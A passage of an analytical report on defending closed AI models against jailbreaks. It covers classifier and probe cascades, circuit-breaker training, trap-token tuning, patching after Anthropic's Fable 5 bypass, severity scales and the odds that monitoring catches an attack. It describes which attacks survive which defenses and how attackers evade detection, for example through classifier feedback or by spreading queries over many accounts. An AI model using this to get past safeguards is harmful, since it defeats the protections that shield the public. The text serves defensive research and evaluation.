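They combined their probe with a language model in a cascade. The system uses the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and runs the language model only for scores in between. When the language model processed about 8 percent of prompts, the cascade made fewer errors than either classifier alone, though the margins of error were wide. Unlike Anthropic's cascade, this one can block a prompt based on the probe's score alone.

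| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | Probe that looks for harm in the whole exchange | Topic classifiers, some of which read activations | Probe that looks for harm in the prompt |
| Second check | Fine-tuned classifier, averaged with the probe | Safety reasoner | Language model, when the probe is unsure |
| Subjects covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity | Cybersecurity |

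The table describes only the systems in these publications. Google (2026) also mentions safety filters outside its models in general terms, for instance.

The companies' test results aren't comparable enough to support a ranking. OpenAI gave four private red-teaming firms a version of Astra that showed which stage had blocked a request, information that STACK's developers advise withholding from the public. The firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require an attack to unlock forbidden behavior without making the model much less capable. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and the company says it has since put mitigations in place. It expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model of this type.

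SecureBio, a nonprofit research group, tested Astra's biology safeguards separately. The safeguards refused 83 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. They also refused 5 percent of harmless requests, up from 1 percent. That is a much higher false positive rate than Anthropic's 0.05 percent, but SecureBio's requests were all about biology, while most of Anthropic's traffic had nothing to do with weapons.

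Kramár and colleagues are the most pessimistic of the three teams. They write that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, which attackers adjust to the defense, and they cite researchers who argue that doing so may be impossible. Anthropic's results are more encouraging, but they come from a system that also checks the model's answers and from tests in which human attackers had a different task.

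### What a surrogate cannot reproduce

Attackers cannot access these probes or other private classifiers. A probe is further protected because its weights apply to one particular model's activations, so even a stolen probe would be useless without that model's parameters. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

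Gupta's proof about text attacks shows why probes don't necessarily prevent transfer. A linear probe has the same form as the output in the proof, a list of weights multiplied by a representation. If a surrogate and a target differ only in their internal coordinates, any probe for the surrogate has a counterpart for the target that gives every prompt the same score. A prompt that gets past one probe therefore gets past the other, even though neither probe would work on the other model. Any protection against text attacks has to come from differences in how the two models represent harmful requests or in what the probes learned from their training data. Real models do differ in more than their coordinates, but nobody has published a measurement of how much that matters for probes.

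Anthropic also argues for probes because an attacker can manipulate a model's final output more easily than its internal representations. To give a useful answer about a weapon, the model presumably has to represent the subject somewhere, even if the prompt disguises it. If that is right, probes make attacks harder whether or not the attacker used a surrogate.

None of the red-teaming distinguishes between these possibilities. Participants attacked the guarded Claude models directly through an API, so the results measure how well the defense stops direct attacks. Cunningham and colleagues don't report a success rate for attacks developed on an open model, or say whether the automated tools that broke the first cascade used one.

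The most relevant evidence on reused attacks comes from the first generation of classifiers, before Anthropic added probes. Several well-known universal jailbreaks that work on models without classifiers did not appear in the successful reports. This fits the finding that prompts developed on an unfiltered model rarely get past a good filter, but the same would be true of any strong classifier.

The results from direct attacks give some reassurance about transferred ones. The red-teamers could send thousands of queries and learn from the answers, while an attacker with a finished prompt from a surrogate model gets one try before the provider can start to notice. But that attacker can practice privately without limit and with full access to the surrogate's internals. To find out which advantage matters more, a provider would have to test direct attacks and prompts developed on an open model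 with its probe on and off, and compare the probe's effect on each.

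## Circuit breakers and other changes to the model itself

Filters and classifiers leave the main model unchanged. A provider can also retrain the model so that a jailbreak fails even if no filter catches it. Ordinary refusal training does this imperfectly because it mostly affects how the model begins its reply. If a jailbreak gets the model past the opening words, the model can still write the rest of the harmful answer.

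*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to disrupt the rest of the answer too. Circuit-breaker training changes the internal representations that a model uses when it produces harmful content. Many prompts can lead to the same harmful answer, so a defense that acts on the answer's representation doesn't have to anticipate every prompt.

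### The two losses

The training needs two sets of text. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful content, and the retain set contains text on which the model should behave as before, such as ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. For a model that already refuses well, the retain set also includes correct refusals. Such a model rarely starts a harmful answer when asked, so Zou and colleagues removed the requests from the harmful examples and kept only the answers. The training could then act on the representations that a jailbroken model would have.

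Training adjusts the model to reduce two losses, which are numbers that measure how far it is from the desired behavior. Both losses compare the new model with a frozen copy of the original. The rerouting loss applies to harmful text:

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h, h′)), where cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ × ‖h′‖)

Here h is the original model's representation of the text and h′ is the new model's. Their cosine similarity depends only on the angle between them. Suppose a representation had just two numbers and the original was (3, 4):

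| New representation | Cosine similarity to (3, 4) | Rerouting loss |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 |

The loss falls to zero once the new representation is at a right angle to the old one, and turning it further doesn't lower the loss. Changing only its length has no effect, since (6, 8) still has a cosine similarity of 1 with (3, 4). Real representations have thousands of numbers, so many directions are at right angles to the original, and any of them brings the loss to zero. The model's later layers then receive something they can't turn into the harmful answer, and the model produces a refusal or incoherent text.

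The retain loss applies to harmless text and is the distance between the old representation g and the new one g′:

retain loss = ‖g − g′‖

If training moves a harmless representation from (1, 2) to (1, 3), the loss is 1. If it moves it to (4, 6), the loss is 5. Unlike cosine similarity, distance also depends on the vectors' lengths, so the loss is zero only if the representation is unchanged.

The total loss is a weighted sum whose weights change over the T steps of training. At step t, the rerouting loss has weight α(1 − t/2T) and the retain loss has weight αt/2T, where α is a constant. The rerouting loss therefore has nearly all the weight at the start and three times the retain loss's weight halfway through, and the two weights are equal at the end.

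Zou and colleagues applied the losses at two layers of the model using low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. When they gave the modified Llama 3 the beginning of a harmful answer, its representations diverged from those of the original model while it was still processing that text. With another prompt, they diverged only after the model had started generating its response.

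### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested two open models, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. The table shows some of the attack success rates before and after circuit-breaker training.

| Attack | Mistral before | Mistral after | Llama 3 before | Llama 3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
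| Jailbreaks written by people | 77.4% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Prompts reused from another model | 85.8% | 17.5% | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| Repeated rewriting by a language model | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Adversarial suffixes | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Answer already begun for the model | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Numbers fed directly into the model | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |

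Across the study's ten conditions, including plain requests with no jailbreak, the average success rate fell from 76.7 to 9.8 percent on Mistral and from 38.1 to 3.8 percent on Llama 3. Mistral originally answered more than half of the plain harmful requests, so ordinary refusal training might have achieved part of its improvement. Llama 3 already refused most of them, which makes its results better evidence for the method.

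The effect on capability was small. On MT-Bench, which grades answers to a range of instructions, Mistral's score fell from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama 3's from 8.05 to 8.00. Averages on tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by half a point or less. Both models also refused harmless requests more often, which these benchmarks don't measure. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the false positive rate rose from 2.0 to 3.4 percent for Mistral and from 2.2 to 6.2 percent for Llama 3. For a public chat service, that increase would probably matter more than the lower benchmark scores.

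The protection also depends on which harms the training data covers. When Zou and colleagues trained models on one category of harm at a time, each model resisted attacks well in its own category. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, carried over to other categories better than training on cybercrime alone. As with a constitutional classifier, the developer has to decide in advance what the model should be unable to produce.

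### Later tests

In July 2024, two other researchers reported that a modified attack of the last kind in the table left the released circuit-broken models with no robustness. Zou and colleagues had called such attacks unrealistically strong, since the attacker must feed the model numbers that no text could produce. Users of a closed model can't do that, so the result matters mainly for models that people can download.

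Attacks spread over a conversation are a more practical problem for closed providers, because anyone who can chat with a model can attempt them. Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single exchanges. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, a 2025 analysis of model activations, cites two earlier studies as showing that one well-known multi-turn jailbreak is highly effective against circuit breakers. Multi-turn attacks may be harder to prepare on a surrogate, though, because the target's replies can change the course of the conversation.

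### Whether circuit breakers break transfer

Circuit-breaker training moves a model's representations of harmful content away from those of the original model. If the original is public and the attacker uses it as the surrogate, the two models no longer represent harmful content in the same way. The similarity score used by Angell and colleagues would barely change, because it is computed on harmless prompts, whose representations the retain loss keeps close to the original's.

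Gupta's proof that text attacks still work after a change of coordinates doesn't apply to circuit breakers, because it assumes that the later part of the network compensates exactly for the change. Circuit-breaker training alters only the harmful representations, and neither of its two losses trains the later layers to compensate.

This gives some reason to expect less transfer. But an attacker who works directly on the circuit-broken model needs the same harmful content, so they face the same disruption. The 2024 results allow a rough comparison of transferred and direct attacks, because one attack reused prompts from another model while others targeted the tested model. The table shows how much of each attack's original success rate remained after the training.

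| Attack | Developed on | Remaining on Mistral | Remaining on Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused prompts | Another model | 20% | 12% |
| Adversarial suffixes | The tested model | 13% | 6% |
| Repeated rewriting | The tested model | 34% | 40% |

These figures suggest that circuit breaker training makes attacks harder in general, rather than mainly blocking transfer. On both models, the reused prompts lost more of their success than one direct attack and less than the other. If the training mainly blocked transfer, they should have lost more than both. The comparison is weak because the three methods differ in more than where the attacker developed the prompts. A better test would use one method and compare prompts developed on the original model with prompts developed on the retrained one.

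### Suffixes from a base model on a tuned copy

An experiment with a different kind of training comes closer to that test. Snare, whose developers also compared it with the 12 defenses mentioned earlier, is a fine-tuning method that draws automated suffix searches toward 100 rare "trap" tokens. The search then either stalls or produces a suffix containing trap tokens, which the provider can recognize. The tuning uses low-rank adaptation and adds about 0.1 percent or less to the number of parameters.

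Du and colleagues tuned Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Vicuna with Snare, then tested suffixes developed on each original model against its tuned copy. The suffixes came from a method designed to transfer well. They succeeded on 38 to 89 percent of requests to the original models and on none to the tuned copies.

Du and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the answer is harmful and the suffix contains no recognizable traps. When they ran the same method directly on the tuned models, it got harmful answers 30 percent of the time, but all 91 prompts that did so contained trap tokens, so the reported success rate was again zero. There is no reason to expect traps in suffixes from the original models, and Du and colleagues classify those suffixes as untraceable. They therefore probably did fail to get harmful answers from the tuned models.

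If so, Snare does weaken transfer in particular. The direct attack's average rate of harmful answers fell from 69 percent to 30 percent, while the reused suffixes lost all of their success. The overall difference between the tuned copy and its original can't explain this. With so few new parameters, the copy is presumably much closer to the original than another company's model is, yet suffixes from the original Llama 3 worked 47 percent of the time on Yi 1.5, an open model from a different developer, and 20 percent of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a closed one.

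Snare's training specifically targets suffix searches, so the result doesn't show that any light fine-tuning would protect a closed model. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to protect much less. When Du and colleagues fine-tuned the same models to refuse the same harmful requests, the success rate of one direct suffix attack fell by half or more on Llama 3 and Vicuna but didn't fall on Qwen. Jailbreaks in Chang's experiment and soft prompts in Gupta's also kept working across fine-tuned versions of one model.

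Closed models also differ from the tuned copies in that an attacker usually has to use another company's open model as the surrogate, not the one that the provider fine-tuned. The zero success rate is most relevant to a provider that builds a private service on a public base model, which attackers can use as the surrogate. Even then, the test covers only one suffix method, and the persona-style prompts that transfer best contain no suffix. Snare reduced the success rate of a set of human-written jailbreaks from 38 to 4 percent on average, but Du and colleagues didn't compare direct and reused versions of those jailbreaks.

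### Released and private versions

A developer that releases a circuit-broken model lets attackers study and change it. They can feed numbers directly into it, as in the attack that eliminated its robustness, test prompts without limit, or retrain it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include leading AI developers, harmful fine-tuning can undo safety training, sometimes with only dozens of examples. The Forum's warning is about safety training in general, but circuit breakers are also added by fine-tuning. If the original model is public, attackers can avoid the circuit breakers by using it instead.

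A closed provider prevents all of this by keeping the weights private. But an openly released circuit-broken model might be a useful surrogate for a private one, especially if both came from the same base model and training data. Zou and colleagues tested each model separately, so their results don't show whether an attack that defeats one circuit breaker also defeats another.

An open-weight developer could also try to make its model a less useful surrogate. Suffixes developed on the Snare-tuned Llama 3 worked on other open models 8 percent of the time on average, compared with 21 percent for suffixes developed on the original. On three closed models, the average fell from 15 to 11 percent. But tuning Qwen made suffixes developed on it more successful on other open models, mainly because their success rate on Yi 1.5 rose from 25 to 51 percent. Attackers can also choose a different surrogate,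 so a closed provider can't rely on this protection.

### Use by major developers

McKenzie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that major developers were not publicly known to have adopted circuit breakers or adversarial training. They suggested that developers might be avoiding these methods because they cause extra refusals and are complicated to implement. The rise in false positives on WildChat supports the first explanation.

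In a draft policy from February 2025, xAI (2025), the company behind the Grok models, listed circuit breakers among the safeguards it might use. By August, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) instead listed safety training, system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and filters. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect in June 2026, lists the same three. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, summarizes the company's approach as model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring, which is too general to show whether OpenAI uses circuit breakers.

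The remark about circuit breakers therefore still seems true, at least of what companies have made public. A company could use the method without announcing it, and xAI doesn't claim that its lists are complete.

Closed providers have publicly adopted a related method that reads the model's representations without changing them. Zou and colleagues also tested this method. They trained probes on the same data and stopped the answer whenever a probe flagged a token. They set the probes to give about the same false positive rate as circuit-breaker training. The table shows average attack success rates over five conditions.

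| Defense | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| Linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| Small neural network as probe | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Circuit-breaker training | 11.2% | 3.1% |

The probes did nearly as well, but on an easier test, because the attackers didn't know about them or try to evade them. A provider can adjust a probe's threshold without changing how the model answers anything else, which may be one reason closed-model providers prefer probes.

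### Adversarial training and reasoning about rules

Zou and colleagues also compared circuit breakers with adversarial training, using R2D2, a Mistral-based model trained against adversarial suffixes. Suffixes succeeded 8 percent of the time on R2D2, slightly less often than on the circuit-broken Mistral. But prompts reused from another model succeeded 69 percent of the time on R2D2, compared with 18 percent on the circuit-broken Mistral. R2D2's training also protected it poorly against most other kinds of attack.

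A closed provider could include attacks developed on popular open models in its training data, as PubDef did for image classifiers. This would give some protection against similar attacks from those models, but the provider would have to keep adding new attacks. xAI may already use some adversarial training, since it states in its 2026 framework that it trains its models to avoid jailbreaks in cybersecurity, though it doesn't describe the method.

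Another approach trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. OpenAI calls its version deliberative alignment. The Frontier Model Forum groups it with methods in which AI systems use written principles to generate training feedback, so developers need fewer human judgments. Reasoning gives the model a chance to recognize a harmful request disguised in an unfamiliar way, which might help against new jailbreaks from any source.

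The Forum warns, however, that current safety training changes a model's behavior without removing the capability, and that rephrasing a request or placing it in a different context can still get past the training. Persona-style prompts work this way. A model that reasons about its rules still has to judge whether a request's stated purpose is genuine, and if an open model accepts that purpose, a closed one may accept it too.

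## Rapid patching after a jailbreak is found

All the safeguards described so far let some jailbreaks through, so providers also need a way to respond when one succeeds. The provider of a closed model can change the safeguards on its own servers, and every user gets the new version at once. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this for copies that people have already downloaded.

### From detection to release

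A typical patch takes six steps:

1. The provider learns of the jailbreak from its own monitoring, an outside report or a bounty program, which pays people for finding weaknesses.
2. Staff reproduce the jailbreak and judge how much harm it makes possible. This is called triage, and it decides how urgently they act.
3. A language model writes many new prompts that apply the same technique to other requests.
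4. Developers retrain a classifier on these variants together with harmless prompts.
5. They run the new classifier on ordinary requests to see how many it wrongly blocks, and adjust its threshold.
6. They release it to all users.

Monitoring can use checks too slow to run while a user waits, such as having a large model or a person review stored conversations. A provider can therefore discover harmful answers that its filters missed.

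A rough formula shows which delays matter. Suppose that the provider notices each use of a jailbreak with probability d, that attackers use it r times a day, and that the patch takes t days after detection. The average number of uses before the patch is then about

1/d + r × t.

Suppose the provider has a 5 percent chance of detecting each use of a jailbreak (d), attackers use it 10 times a day (r), and a patch takes 3 days (t). Attackers then use the jailbreak about 20 times before the provider notices and another 30 times before the patch arrives. Doubling the detection rate would prevent 10 of these 50 uses, while patching in one day would prevent 20. If one person uses the jailbreak once a month, the total number of uses depends almost entirely on the detection rate.

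### Early signs of patching in 2023

Providers seem to have patched against transferred attacks within months of the 2023 demonstration. When Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM later that year, they couldn't reproduce the earlier success rates on GPT-4 and PaLM 2, and they thought provider fixes were the most likely reason. The success rate for a single suffix on GPT-4 fell from 29 percent to between 3 and 6 percent.

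The evidence for PaLM 2 is weaker. The attack success rate fell from 36 percent to between 25 and 28 percent, and the looser scoring in the original test might explain the drop. The two teams also used different suffixes, and Robey's may have transferred less well, although those from Vicuna still worked on 29 percent of requests to GPT-3.5.

If OpenAI did patch GPT-4, it probably did more than block the published strings. Robey's team also used suffixes from Llama 2, which the original researchers had not used to create their attacks on closed models, and these did even worse on GPT-4 than those from Vicuna. An outsider can't tell whether the cause was a new filter, further training or a different version of the model.

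### Learning from one example

Providers would like to block a whole jailbreak technique after seeing a single example of it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether this is possible. They used six jailbreak strategies, including repeated rewriting by a language model, ciphers, and conversations that approach a forbidden subject gradually. For each strategy, they also prepared a variant that the defense would not see in training, such as a different cipher.

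The targets were GPT-4o, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. Llama Guard 2, an earlier version of Meta's classifier, checked the inputs to each model. The researchers gave the defense one successful example of each strategy, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write 1,000 imitations per strategy, and then compared five ways of using them.

Fine-tuning the input classifier worked best. On average across the three targets, it reduced the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 for the observed strategies and more than 15 for the unseen variants. An attack that had worked on 48 percent of requests would fall to about 0.2 percent in its original form and about 3 percent in a new variant.

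In another method, a language model wrote regular expressions, which are text patterns a program can search for. With one example per strategy, these reduced the success of the observed strategies more than 15-fold, but they did considerably worse on the unseen variants. A pattern can match an attack's wording without capturing its technique.

The generated variants account for much of the classifier's success. When Peng and colleagues trained the classifier only on repeated copies of the observed prompts, attacks succeeded 12 percent of the time, averaged over the observed and unseen versions. Training with 1,000 generated variants per strategy lowered the rate to about 1.3 percent. The choice of model to write the variants mattered less. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest reduced the success rate by about 40 percent, though the rate did not fall steadily as the models got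 stronger.

The classifier refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before. The researchers had adjusted its threshold to keep refusals at their original level, and the harmless prompts for both training and testing came from the WildChat collection of ChatGPT conversations. They acknowledge that fitting the classifier to that collection may partly explain why the increase was so small. A service with different users might see more false positives.

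The test also put attackers at an unusual disadvantage, because the researchers chose the unseen variants in advance and nobody adjusted an attack after trying it on the patched classifier. The researchers warn that attackers who know how a provider generates its patches might design attacks to get around the method. And because the classifier saw an example of every strategy, the results provide little evidence about how it would handle an entirely new one.

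None of the six strategies was an adversarial suffix, so the results don't show whether a patch against one suffix would also stop others from the same surrogate.

Peng and colleagues don't recommend relying on patches for every kind of harm. Patching suits misuse that takes many exchanges or does a little damage each time, because the provider can act before the damage adds up. A patch comes too late if a single answer can cause a disaster.

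### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

The best-documented patch of a public model involved Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released together with Claude Mythos 5, a product built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for everyone, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), except for the telephone call, which Axios reported in *They screwed us* (2026).

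| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive calls the US Treasury Secretary about possible jailbreaks |
| June 12 | The US government applies export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models |
| June 26 | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to some US organizations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the export controls |
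| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Export controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone.

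Anthropic then trained a classifier to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that answers in the remaining cases may lack the detail an attacker would need. That figure corresponds to Peng's results for strategies in the same form in which they were observed. Peng's defenses were less effective against variants, and Anthropic gives no figure for variants of this technique.

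The 18 days of export controls don't measure how fast Anthropic can patch, since they include time spent reviewing the evidence and talking with the government. Suspending the model prevented further use of the jailbreak, but it also stopped all legitimate use.

### How dangerous the bypass was

Government officials and Anthropic gave very different accounts of the episode. Administration officials told Axios that Anthropic had failed to honor a recent executive order on cybersecurity and had not taken the problem seriously. Their complaint was partly about the company's conduct, which testing the model can't settle.

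Anthropic argued that the bypass had exposed no unusual capability. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, an attacker could have done the same work with a downloaded model.

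Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but at least one outside expert viewed the prompts similarly. Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity executive who had read Amazon's report, described them as ordinary requests to find and fix bugs. In a passage Willison quotes, she wrote, "The prompts worked because they were defensive requests." On this view, removing the ability from a model would also make it worse at repairing software.

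Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The comparison with weaker models is more useful evidence because it concerns what this jailbreak made possible. But that comparison doesn't show what the next jailbreak might do, and officials who saw a bypass within days of the launch had some reason to worry about that.

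In a separate dispute the same week, a hacker announced a jailbreak soon after Fable 5's launch, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, wrote while Fable 5 was still offline that such weaknesses are fundamental to machine learning and will make headlines again. It called for the government to set up a predictable process for judging how much risk a jailbreak poses.

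### The safety margin

Anthropic says Amazon's technique reached a borderline behavior that Anthropic's classifiers block only as a precaution. The company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a zone it calls the safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin helps the classifier catch jailbreaks that make a request look less harmful than it is. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, and the truly dangerous ones score above 0.6. A jailbreak that lowers a dangerous request's score from 0.7 to 0.5 would get past a threshold of 0.6 but not a threshold of 0.4. However, the lower threshold also blocks every undisguised request that scores between 0.4 and 0.6.

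In a follow-up post, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups:

| Group | Example | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging and fixing known flaws | Allow, apart from false positives |

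The boundary between the two middle groups depends partly on what competitors' models can do. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that no other widely available model can find, but it considers finding the rest useful to defenders. As other models improve, including open-weight ones, more of this work should move into the low-risk group.

The margin makes a jailbreak report harder to interpret, because an answer that is normally blocked isn't necessarily dangerous. Anthropic calls a bypass minor if it reaches only the margin or ambiguous requests just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behavior, and a universal one unlocks a whole class. At the end of June, Anthropic classified every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor and said nobody had found a universal one.

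Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more. A provider patching under pressure is likely to err toward blocking, since a missed attack would be far more embarrassing than a few thousand refused debugging questions.

When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the system tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. This makes false positives less harmful, because the user may still get a good answer. But in Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. If Opus 4.8 answers such requests when they are rerouted, the patch mainly changes which model responds and has less effect on what the user can obtain.

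An attacker can also learn from the notice that a classifier, not the model, stopped the request. McKenzie and colleagues advise providers to hide this, but Anthropic evidently decided that legitimate users needed to know.

### Rating a jailbreak's severity

The dispute over Fable 5 was largely about how serious the bypass was, which the industry had no agreed way to judge. Anthropic therefore began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale that scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

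| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

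The sum of the four scores determines a provisional Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if, for example, no fix is likely soon or the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another.

A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other properties. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell just before then would have been severe, but one that does so today scores zero because every vulnerability scanner already detects the flaw.

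Amazon's jailbreak would probably have been rated CJS-0 under this rule if Anthropic's tests of weaker models are correct. The rule is sensible because a bypass that gives an attacker nothing new does little harm. But the rating depends on a comparison with other models that the provider may run itself, and the provider has a financial reason to find that those models can do the same.

A transferred jailbreak would tend to score high on the third and fourth criteria. It is complete before it is used on the target, and if its developer has published it, anyone can copy it. Its capability gain depends on how much more capable the target is than the open models, including the surrogate. An attacker has little reason to transfer a jailbreak if the surrogate, with its own safeguards defeated, can already do the task.

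Other developers have since taken up the idea. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system modeled on CVSS, the standard scale for software vulnerabilities (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). It grades a jailbreak by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, criteria that closely match those in Anthropic's draft.

### Reports and unfinished repairs

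A severity scale helps only if reports reach the provider and lead to action. Anthropic said in June that it was setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It promised to begin preliminary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity. It also opened a program for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform companies use to receive reports of security flaws.

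Outside researchers are less satisfied with how reporting works. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests unreleased models for many of the large developers. He and his co-authors write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Even when FAR.AI goes through its contacts, the companies listen but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for any fix and don't guarantee one.

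The New York Times reported in May 2026 (in an article The Spokesman-Review also carried) that a loophole was still open weeks after the security company LayerX had told Anthropic about it. The delay doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic ignored the report, because closing the loophole could have hindered people who use Anthropic's model to defend their systems.

The second case is a complaint that spread in early December. The Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, in *Anthropic* (2026), attributes it to an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. A security researcher working with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had found seven ways to jailbreak language models, two of which worked on Claude. The researcher reported them to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock market listing in November, the researcher retried one, a technique called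 Inception, and exactly the same prompts still worked. The researcher says Anthropic has not answered messages about it.

This is one person's account, and "resolved" could mean several things. Anthropic might have closed the report without changing anything, fixed one model and not another, or made a fix that stopped working when a new model replaced the old one. The last can happen whenever developers patch a jailbreak by retraining the main model, because the next model doesn't automatically inherit the fix. A separate classifier that reads only text can stay in place when the model behind it changes.

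If the account is accurate, the failure is more troubling than a new jailbreak would be, because blocking exact copies of a known prompt is the easiest part of patching. The methods that Peng and colleagues tested go well beyond that. A provider can guard against such failures by keeping every reported prompt and testing each new model on all of them before release.

A jailbreak named Inception had been public for much longer. The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), a vulnerability note published that April, describes it as a technique based on imagined scenarios that affected several companies' services. If this is the technique in the December complaint, providers had about 19 months to deal with it. A jailbreak that works on several services also needs a patch from each provider, since one company's fix doesn't protect another's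 customers.

### What monitoring can notice

Patching starts only after someone notices the attack, and transferred attacks send the provider few queries to notice. Red-teamers sent about 53,000 queries for each high-risk vulnerability they found in Anthropic's older classifier design. Other direct attackers may need fewer, but someone who has already developed a jailbreak on an open-weight surrogate may need only a handful.

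Suppose monitoring has a 1 percent chance of detecting each suspicious query, independently of the others. The chance of detecting at least one of n such queries is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Queries to the closed model | Chance that the provider notices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% |

An attacker would need only four queries to try all four suffixes from the 2023 demonstration on one request. Real queries aren't independent, and an attacker can spread them over many accounts, so the lower rows are optimistic. Better monitoring would help, but The New York Times' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) reports that companies have to track an enormous volume of activity and hesitate to bar legitimate users.

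A popular jailbreak is much easier to catch because thousands of people soon send similar prompts and some of them post the results. Patching therefore protects least against someone who keeps a jailbreak private and uses it rarely. Bounties can help against private jailbreaks if a well-meaning researcher finds the same technique first, which is more likely when the researcher and the attacker start from the same popular open models.

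A patch blocks a known technique wherever the prompt came from, and leaves the closed model's resemblance to the surrogate unchanged. Comparing transferred with direct attacks therefore gives no reason to call it specific to transfer. In June 2026, Willison asked whether Anthropic had ever dealt with the class of attacks from the 2023 demonstration, and found the constitutional classifiers to be the most relevant work. Those classifiers guard against jailbreaks of any origin on certain subjects, but they don't repair the weakness that lets suffixes transfer.

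Even so, repeated patching makes the surrogate less useful for predicting which attacks will work on the closed system, because the provider updates its classifier in response to new attacks while the open model stays the same. An attacker whose jailbreak has stopped working can develop another on the same surrogate, but has to try it on the closed system to learn whether it gets past the updated classifier. Each failed attempt gives the provider another chance to notice.

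## How deployed closed models hold up against reused attacks

If filters and patches work, a known jailbreak should fail on a closed service. The broadest public test of this is the *AI Security Leaderboard*, which FAR.AI launched in July 2026. For it, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined known jailbreak techniques and tried the same combinations on closed flagship models from four companies. They did not adjust any attack after seeing how a model responded.

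### The FAR.AI test

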